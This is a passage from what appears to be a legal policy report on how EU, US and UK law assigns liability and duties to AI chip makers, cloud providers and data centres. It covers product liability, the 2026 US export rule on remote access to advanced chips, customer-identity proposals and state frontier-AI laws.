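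Liability under the directive is strict, so a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Component makers can be liable too. If a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product, or connects one to it, and the component makes the product defective, the victim can sue both companies. But the component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. A chip maker could use this defence if the developer had designed the model badly.

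The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a "related service" as a component of a product. This exception matters for cloud computing. A related service is a digital service that a product needs to perform at least one of its functions. The directive's introductory text gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example and excludes internet access.

| Infrastructure company | Is it covered? |
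|---|---|
| Chip or server maker | Yes, if its hardware is defective |
| Cloud provider selling its own AI model or software | Yes, as the maker of that software |
| Cloud provider renting out plain computing power | Uncertain: possibly a related service |
| Data centre landlord | Probably not, since a building is not a product under the directive |

Plain computing power falls between the two examples. An AI system that monitors patients from the cloud stops working if the servers fail, which makes the servers resemble the traffic data. But a provider could argue that, like an internet company, it supplies a general utility without knowing anything about the product. The Court of Justice of the European Union may eventually have to decide.

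Even a provider covered by the directive is liable only if its service was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. An outage that disables a patient monitor might count as a defect, but a server that works normally while a customer uses it for an attack probably would not be defective. The directive therefore addresses failures of the service more than harmful uses of it.

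However, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who got in through a security flaw in its product. American fertiliser makers escaped liability partly because criminals had intervened, but that argument would not help a company whose own defect let the criminal in.

The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The Ukrainian plaintiffs in Texas have no comparable help, and they have struggled to trace chips from a factory to a missile.

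Only people, not companies, can claim compensation. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. The families of the hospital's patients could therefore sue, but the hospital could not, nor could shops that lost a week's sales because a payment network failed.

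## What must chip sellers and data centres check under United States export law?

United States export law sets out some checks in advance, whereas under tort law an infrastructure company has to guess how much care a court will later expect. The government can punish a company that skips the export checks even if nobody has been hurt. Since 19 November 2026, companies that supply advanced AI chips to foreign data centres have had to ask who rents the computing power.

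The Bureau of Industry and Security ("the Bureau"), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### How export controls work

The Bureau keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, which includes AI chips above a set level of performance and the servers that contain them. Whether a company needs a licence to ship a listed chip depends on where the chip is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Some uses require a licence even for unlisted goods. For example, a company needs a licence to send an ordinary laptop abroad if it knows that the buyer will use it to develop biological weapons.

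The controls still apply after a chip is exported. A Malaysian company may need a licence to send a controlled chip on to another country (a reexport), or to change the chip's user or use within Malaysia (an in-country transfer). The regulations also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC has to follow them in Taiwan.

Some licence requirements apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that this includes awareness of a high probability that the use or user is forbidden. The seller doesn't need proof to have such knowledge. The Bureau can also infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts.

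Sellers must look out for warning signs, which the Bureau calls red flags, such as a buyer who won't say what the goods are for or whose business has no use for them. A seller who notices a red flag must resolve it before shipping. If there are none, the Bureau's general guidance lets the seller rely on what the buyer says, unless a specific rule requires more, as the rules for AI chips now do.

A company that wilfully breaks export law commits a crime. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The Bureau can also impose civil penalties without proving that a violation was wilful. The maximum civil penalty per violation is either twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. The fixed sum was originally $300,000 and is adjusted for inflation.

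In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million civil penalty for selling more than 7 million drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. Seagate had made the drives abroad and said it had believed the sales were lawful. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

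Both cases concerned physical shipments, so they offer little guidance on how the Bureau would treat a seller whose customer kept the chips and rented them to someone else.

### What foundries must check

The Bureau's first detailed customer-check rules applied to chip factories. In 2024 investigators found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei could not lawfully buy such chips. TSMC had made the chip for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. A chip factory makes the designs its customers send, so it can be misled about what a chip is for and who will receive it.

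The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded with a presumption. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export certain advanced logic chips, the Bureau assumes that they are controlled chips for data centres. The company must then get any licence that such chips need, unless it can overcome the presumption. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes three ways to do so:

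- The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a United States arms embargo, and verifies how many transistors it has.
- An approved packaging company verifies the transistor count.

A transistor count is useful because a foundry can check it without trusting the customer. The January 2025 rule generally set the limit at 30 billion transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. A customer that lies about a chip's purpose would still struggle to hide a large AI chip's size from the company that packages it.

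Designers and packagers must apply to join the approved lists, according to an April notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). The 2025 rule also required foundries to vet authorized designers and report their dealings with them to the Bureau.

In November 2026 the Bureau closed the two transistor-count routes to designers that are based in, or have a parent in, one of three groups of countries it treats as higher risk, unless the designer is approved or authorized. The change affects some American allies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

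### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy advanced AI chips could apparently rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to a surge in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres that served Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close that gap. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while the Bureau collects comments. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips or servers if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP".

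A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a United States arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

TPP, or total processing performance, is the Bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. It multiplies the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum across all the chips in a group, so the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold is

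12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

The 758th chip takes the total over the limit. Newer chips reach it sooner, as these estimates from the National Law Review article show.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
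| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau never enforced and has now formally repealed, would have let companies export 26.9 million TPP per customer each year without a licence. In May 2025 the Bureau advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, while the 95 servers that hold about 760 H100s draw only around 1 megawatt.

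The threshold is also far below what a developer needs for the largest training runs. 758 H100s would take more than 19 years to complete the run of 10²⁶ operations that Heim and colleagues considered. The rule therefore covers customers who are far from able to train a model on that scale, though 758 chips are enough to train smaller models or run finished ones for many users.

The threshold measures capacity, and the rule's summary of it mentions no minimum rental period. The threshold therefore seems to apply to a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week, but not to one that rents 700 for five years.

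### Linked data centres and customers' customers

The rule counts a customer's access across all "linked" data centres, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the customer across them. Data centres are linked if they are connected so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The link can be digital, so the sites need not be close together. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Japan and 400 in Malaysia from the same linked network, it has access to about 12.7 million TPP.

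Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator must add together the access of two unrelated Chinese companies that rent 400 chips each. The rule refers to access by "companies", which suggests that the operator might have to, and a cautious operator would count both.

The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Japan, and neither the start-up nor its parent is a restricted company. The data centre may still need a licence if the start-up uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, helps to train one, or provides a model to a Chinese company. The last condition could cover an ordinary business that sells access to its model online and has Chinese customers. To know whether the rule applies, the data centre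 would have to find out whether its customer sells to Chinese companies.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects this to require changes to data centres' contracts with their customers and to those customers' contracts with their own clients. Katten recommends that data centres ask customers what they will use the chips for, forbid resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit and suspend customers. Export law thus imposes a duty on one company, which uses contracts to pass much of the work to its customers and their clients.

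### What a seller must find out

A chip or server supplier must get enough information from a data centre about how it checks its customers, and be able to give it to the Bureau. The supplier is not expected to investigate every customer itself. The data centre's checks must cover whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers are expected to keep records of this.

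If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, that is a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead, the Bureau will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier then needs a licence, and shipping without one is a violation.

Negligence and aiding-and-abetting law can discourage a company from investigating its customers, but the presumption encourages it to investigate, because a supplier that asks no questions is in a worse position than one that asks and gets a satisfactory answer.

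Data centres may still resist, since few companies want to tell a supplier who their customers are. Suppliers will also struggle to verify their answers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence will not help much, because it does not show who is renting a chip.

According to Jones Day, even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that using the chips to provide restricted companies with more than the threshold amount will require a licence, and that the buyer would have to get it.

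### Duties after the chips arrive

A data centre may buy chips lawfully and take on a large Chinese customer a year later. The Bureau treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in place and keep the same owner. The operator therefore needs a licence before it starts serving that customer, whether or not it took part in the original import.

This also applies to data centres that American cloud companies operate abroad, for which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because, as the National Law Review article explains, their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s from Amazon in Singapore could trigger the licence requirement, while the same rental in Virginia would not.

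Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions".

The rule does not define "significant volume". Most law firms take it to mean more than 12 million TPP, and the Bureau seems to as well, but an operator just below that figure cannot be certain.

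The Bureau will decide applications for the new data-centre licences case by case. Katten notes that the Bureau will normally refuse direct sales to restricted companies, except for some lower-performance chips going to China or Macau. From January 2026, buyers of chips under that narrower policy had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

### Five more countries and the exceptions

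The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, because the Bureau thinks the risk of diversion there is too high. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

Buyers based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the shipments. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without one of these licences, but would still need a data-centre licence if it knew the site would serve restricted companies above the threshold.

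The main exception to the data-centre control is for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media use to rank or suggest products and content. A system that does anything else, such as generating new text, images or software, does not qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to the Bureau.

Katten has found an inconsistency in this exception. One passage in the rule's introduction says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence, which would leave them no better off than anyone else. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

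Shipments already on their way on 19 November could also go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

### Does the Bureau have the power to do this?

The Bureau used to advise that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network. It took this position in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

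The Bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its powers to cover remote access through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It had not become law when the Bureau issued its rule. WilmerHale infers that the Bureau thought it needed new legislation, and says it is unclear whether existing law authorises every part of the rule.

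The Bureau's legal case is strongest when someone ships new chips. Export law has long let it restrict a shipment because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and renting them to a restricted company is one such use. The Bureau can also argue that it is regulating the chip and leaving the 2009 advice about services largely intact. The Legal 500 article similarly describes the rule as narrowing the old position without entirely overturning it.

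The Bureau's case is weaker for chips that are already installed. When a data centre in Japan takes on a Chinese customer, it ships nothing and keeps full control of its machines. The Bureau has to argue that the chips' "end use" has changed, but the operator can answer that it is still renting out computing power, as before. The 90-day deadline is even harder to defend, because it covers customers who were there before the rule took effect, and their use of the chips may not have changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

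A second dispute is about past exports. An October 2023 rule already required a licence to export advanced chips "for" a restricted company. The Bureau now says that this covers chips for a data centre where a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, and in 2025 the Bureau said it would not enforce restrictions that would have curbed such services to China. A company facing a penalty for those years would have a good argument that it lacked fair notice. Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before reporting themselves.

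A direct challenge to the rule would be difficult. Companies usually challenge federal regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau from most of it, including its provisions on court review. A company could still argue that the Bureau had exceeded its powers, perhaps as a defence if the Bureau tried to punish it. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which would help the company's case.

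The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the Bureau may change the rule afterwards.

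### Bills in Congress

Besides the Remote Access Security Act, members of Congress have proposed two other important bills on chip exports. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, opposes it. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its chief executive John Neuffer objected to compulsory on-chip mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

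The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### How far do these rules reach catastrophic misuse?

The Bureau justifies the remote-access rule partly by catastrophic risk, saying that foreign adversaries could use advanced AI to develop more effective weapons of mass destruction. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to these concerns.

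But the checks concern where a customer is based and who owns it. They cover a Chinese retailer that rents 800 H100s in Japan to train a harmless translation model, but not a French criminal who rents 50 chips in Ireland, or an American one who rents 5,000 in Texas, to attack a hospital. OpenAI's July tests would also have raised no concern under this rule, because OpenAI is an American company.

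Older export rules on weapons do depend on what the customer is doing. A company needs a licence to export anything, to any country, if it knows that the recipient will use it to develop or produce chemical or biological weapons. Similar rules cover nuclear weapons and missiles, with some exemptions for allies. If a chip maker learned that a customer in Germany was designing a nerve agent, it would need a licence to send that customer more chips.

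A related rule on services may matter more to cloud providers. American companies and citizens may not knowingly support the development or use of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, even if they export nothing. "Support" includes performing a service that they know may help. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that this could apply to Americans who help to train AI models for weapons programmes in China and other embargoed countries. Because the rule on chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide, it could also cover an American provider that knowingly rents computing power to such a weapons project in an allied country.

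These rules have two large gaps. They cover particular kinds of weapon, so they would not stop a cloud provider from serving a domestic customer whose AI agents were shutting down hospitals or power grids. They also depend on the provider's knowledge, and the remote-access rule's presumption does not apply to them. A provider that receives credible evidence that a customer is building a biological weapon must stop helping, and it cannot avoid this duty by deliberately ignoring the evidence. But export law does not require a provider that has seen no warning signs to examine the customer's work for them.

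## What does other United States law require of computing providers?

Outside export law, no general federal rule requires American cloud providers to verify their customers' identities or tell the government about large AI training runs. The Commerce Department proposed both duties in 2024, but neither is binding. California's catastrophic-risk law is in force, but it covers companies that train AI models, not companies that only rent out chips.

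### What emergency powers already require

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Most American sanctions are based on this law. A cloud provider in the United States may not serve anyone on the Treasury Department's list of blocked persons. Executive Order 13694, issued in 2015, lets the Treasury add people responsible for serious foreign cyberattacks to that list.

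These sanctions already apply to providers. The Treasury can impose a civil penalty even if a company did not know that its customer was on the sanctions list, so providers have a strong reason to screen customers' names. But screening will not catch an attacker who is not on the list or who gives a false name.

### The customer check that Commerce proposed

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump issued *Executive Order Taking Additional Steps* (No. 13984), which directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to check the identity of their foreign customers. The order's stated reason is that foreign hackers rent American servers, then switch to others and destroy the evidence before investigators can trace them. The order imposes no duty on providers until Commerce issues a final rule.

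President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in October 2023, added reporting requirements for AI training. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) cited the same emergency powers. Commerce combined the two orders in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published that January.

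The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing resources on which customers run software they choose. This includes free trials and services that only store data or carry internet traffic. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would need the same information about anyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it. It would then have to verify these identities, log the internet addresses the customer uses, and keep the records for two years after the account is closed or last used.

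Each provider could design its own procedures to suit its size and risks. It would have to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. Its foreign resellers would need similar procedures, and the provider would have to cut off a reseller that refused to comply with the reporting rules. Commerce could also order providers to limit or ban accounts from a country or person linked to cyberattacks.

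The AI part of the proposed rule would require a provider to report within 15 days when it knew that a foreign customer's deal could result in training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Commerce left the technical threshold for a later rule. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the report would give the customer's identity, estimated number of operations, training dates and type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the trained model and list any recent thefts.

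The provider would not have to report what the model was for or whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities. Commerce could ask follow-up questions, but the provider itself would have no duty to assess catastrophic risk.

The proposal would place the duty on the company providing the computing service. In one of its examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a building that a third company owns. The American company, not the building's owner, would have to report the training run. Chip makers would have no duties under the proposal unless they also rented out computing power.

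Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* noted that the proposal created no immediate obligations. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still lists the rule as proposed. The draft's penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, therefore do not yet apply.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce therefore still has presidential instructions to write the identity-check rules, but its instruction to require AI training reports is gone. It would probably need a new order to finish that part of the proposal.

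### How the proposal differs from Egan and Heim's scheme

The 2021 order was about hackers in general. In 2023, Egan and Heim described how the United States could use customer checks to oversee advanced AI. They based their scheme on banking law, which requires banks to identify customers, examine risky ones more closely and report suspicious activity.

Their checks would begin at a threshold of computing power, initially around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. The government would adjust this threshold as training methods improved. At the time, only a handful of models would have reached it, and the authors expected most of the cost to fall on large, well-funded companies. Providers could use their billing records to estimate each customer's total computing use.

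The provider would keep records of the directors, owners and stated purpose of each customer above the threshold, and check them against government registers. It would also watch for changes, such as signs that a customer's machines were training a model when the customer had said it would run a finished one.

The provider would send the government reports on customers who matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs could include ties to a sanctioned company, unclear funding or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.

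Commerce's identity checks cover far more customers than Egan and Heim's scheme would, because they apply however little computing power a customer rents. A foreign attacker who rented 50 chips from an American company to attack the hospital in the earlier examples would have to pass an identity check, but Egan and Heim's scheme wouldn't cover such a small customer. They accept this limit and say that other safeguards should deal with dangerous models that need little computing power.

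Commerce's proposal exempts American customers once the provider has established that they are American. It also counts anyone located in the United States as a "U.S. person", so a foreign hacker working from Texas would be exempt. Egan and Heim's scheme has no such exemption. A provider can learn very little about whether an AI model is dangerous from a customer's nationality, and the exemption seems to exist mainly because the emergency statute is about foreign threats.

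### Would customer checks work?

When Commerce first asked for views in 2021, some respondents said skilled hackers would evade identity checks. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued the proposed solutions would be ineffective. An attacker with stolen documents or control of an honest customer's account could still gain access. Even so, payment records and internet addresses could help investigators after an attack, which was one of the original order's main purposes.

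Customers could also avoid a computing threshold by splitting a large job into small ones. Egan and Heim compare this to "structuring" in banking, where people break up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Providers could catch more of this by sharing information, but Egan and Heim warn that competition law may restrict such sharing.

Enforcement of a legal duty matters as much as its wording. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

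The industry's main difficulty with the AI reports was that providers can't see what customers are doing. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the trade group i2Coalition, argued that providers should be able to rely on a customer's own statement about its model. That would protect privacy and keep costs down, but the reports would depend on the honesty of the people the government was worried about. A better compromise would let providers rely on such statements unless billing records or usage patterns contradicted them. The draft already suggests this approach, because it uses export law's definition of knowledge.

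### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to ensure that American industry can supply what national defence needs, and it does not have the same focus on foreigners. It lets the president demand information from companies through surveys, and the Bureau has long used this power to study defence suppliers.

Biden's 2023 order relied on the Act to require reports from AI developers and, more unusually, from owners of large computing clusters, who had to disclose each cluster's location and computing power. The order's interim threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed at 8-bit precision takes about 50,500 Nvidia H100s, nearly 67 times the 758 that trigger the 2026 export rule. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

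In September 2024 the Bureau proposed making the reports quarterly. Developers would have described their training runs, safety tests and security measures. The reporting rule would have covered American companies and companies that trained models on their own machines, which the cloud proposal left out. Cluster owners would have had to tell the government that their clusters existed, but would not have had to check their customers or prevent misuse.

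The Bureau had not finalised this rule when Trump revoked Biden's order, so the proposal binds nobody. The survey power comes from the statute, so revoking the order did not remove it. A president could use it again for AI, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant part of the Act.

Critics of the 2024 proposal argued that Congress had not intended a defence survey power to support ongoing regulation of AI. The Bureau's best answer is that the armed forces may depend on these models and need to know whether they are reliable and secure. This is a good argument for collecting information, but it would be a much weaker basis for ordering a cloud provider to drop a dangerous customer.

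### Reporting cyberattacks

In 2022, Congress passed a separate reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It requires covered companies to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule and moved its target to May 2026.

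The Act applies to companies in "critical infrastructure" sectors, which include information technology, energy and health care, but leaves the agency to define which companies are covered. The agency's April 2024 proposal would cover most companies in these sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, and some smaller ones because of what they do. The largest cloud providers would easily qualify.

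The Act deals mainly with risk to the provider's own service. A provider must report if hackers break in and disrupt its operations. If a customer uses the provider's machines to attack a hospital and the service keeps running, the provider may have nothing to report, because the hospital suffered the incident. Modal could have argued in July 2026 that it had nothing to report, since it says its own platform was never compromised.

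Companies also file these reports after an attack has started, though a fast report may help protect the next target. The Act keeps the reports out of evidence in lawsuits, which removes one reason not to report. The underlying facts and records remain available to victims, so a provider that ignored warnings could still face a negligence claim.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

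SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
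- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

The hospital attack could meet this definition if enough patients were hurt and an AI system carried it out without meaningful oversight. The model's developer would then have duties under SB 53, but the company renting out the chips would not. Google can be covered because it trains models, regardless of its cloud business.

SB 53 can still affect infrastructure companies through contracts. A large developer must explain in its plan how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. If it stores those weights on rented machines, it has a reason to require strong security in its contract with the cloud provider. The provider would owe that contractual duty to the developer, and the state would have no direct claim against the provider under SB 53.

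New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates large AI developers. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. A company does not become a developer under either law merely by supplying chips. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier AI.

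### California's vetoed duty on computing clusters

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have regulated infrastructure companies directly, as well as developers. It would have placed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million.

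The operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models, which none of the other customer checks discussed here expressly required.

| | Egan and Heim's scheme | Commerce's 2024 proposal | SB 1047 |
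|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers would the provider check? | Those above a computing threshold | Foreign customers of any size | Those using enough computing power to train a covered model |
| Would it ask about purpose? | Yes | Not as part of the basic identity check | Yes |
| What would the government receive? | Reports on high-risk customers | Reports on large foreign training runs | Records, if the state attorney general asked |
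| Could the provider have to stop a customer? | Yes, if the government restricted that customer | Yes, after failed verification or an order from Commerce | It would need the ability to do so |
| Status | Research proposal | Not final | Vetoed |

SB 1047 would have required operators to learn more about their largest customers than any current American law does. It would have done little about the hospital attack if the attacker rented only a few chips, because its duties would have applied only to much larger rentals.

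Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost although smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. That objection also applies to the cluster provisions, but it is a reason to add duties that cover small-scale misuse. Checking the largest customers could still be useful. California's later bill, SB 53, kept duties for developers but left out those for cluster operators.

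### The June order and the September accord

An executive order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory federal licensing of AI. Cloud providers therefore cannot carry out Heim and colleagues' idea of making a large training run conditional on a federal licence. Congress could still create a licensing system, and a later president could revoke the order. Export licences for chips are separate, as the Bureau's November rule shows.

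On 29 September 2026, the heads of Nvidia, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. In it, companies that train and deploy frontier models promise to monitor them for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

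These controls apply to the companies' models. Nvidia also develops AI models, so it could apply the controls to any that count as frontier models. The accord's most relevant statement for Nvidia's chip business is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The four quoted commitments do not include identifying buyers, tracking chips, investigating resellers or ceasing to supply a dangerous customer, so Nvidia could carry out all four without changing how it sells chips.

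The accord also does not cover some major infrastructure companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. So the two largest cloud providers and Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips made no promise under the accord. Google signed, but none of the four controls mentions its cloud customers.

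The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company has considerable freedom to decide what compliance means. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the move towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

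The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning their commitments into law may make sense. They could use those meetings to add customer checks for chips and cloud services. If Congress enacted only the four current controls, a company that only supplied computing power would still have no new duty to assess what its customers might do with it.

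## What do European and British laws require of cloud and data centre operators?

European Union law requires cloud and data centre operators to assess the risks to their services, protect them and report serious incidents. The United Kingdom has similar rules for cloud providers, and its Parliament is close to extending them to data centres. But nearly all of these duties concern risk to the service, and an operator can meet them without considering how customers might use its computers. EU law has two main exceptions. A company that develops one of the most advanced AI models must assess how people might use it, and a hosting company that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must tell the authorities.

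### Security duties under NIS2

The EU's main cybersecurity law is the NIS2 Directive of 2022 ("NIS" stands for network and information systems). Member states had to write its rules into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. The directive covers cloud providers, data centre operators and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems. It exempts most small companies. Makers of electronics and machinery, including European chip factories, have the same security duties but are supervised less strictly.

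Article 21 requires these companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the network and information systems they use. The measures must include risk analysis, backups, access controls and plans for handling incidents. How much a company must do depends partly on how likely an incident is and how badly it would affect society and the economy. In this respect Article 21 resembles Learned Hand's test for negligence.

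Article 21 probably doesn't require providers to manage the risk that customers will use their services to cause harm. The risks a company must manage are risks to the systems it uses, and those systems face no obvious risk when a customer attacks a hospital from rented machines that are working properly. A regulator could argue for a broader reading, because the article also requires companies to limit the effect of incidents on "other services", such as a hospital's, and the directive's definition of an incident isn't confined to the company's own systems. But a provider fined for failing to foresee the attack would have good grounds for appeal.

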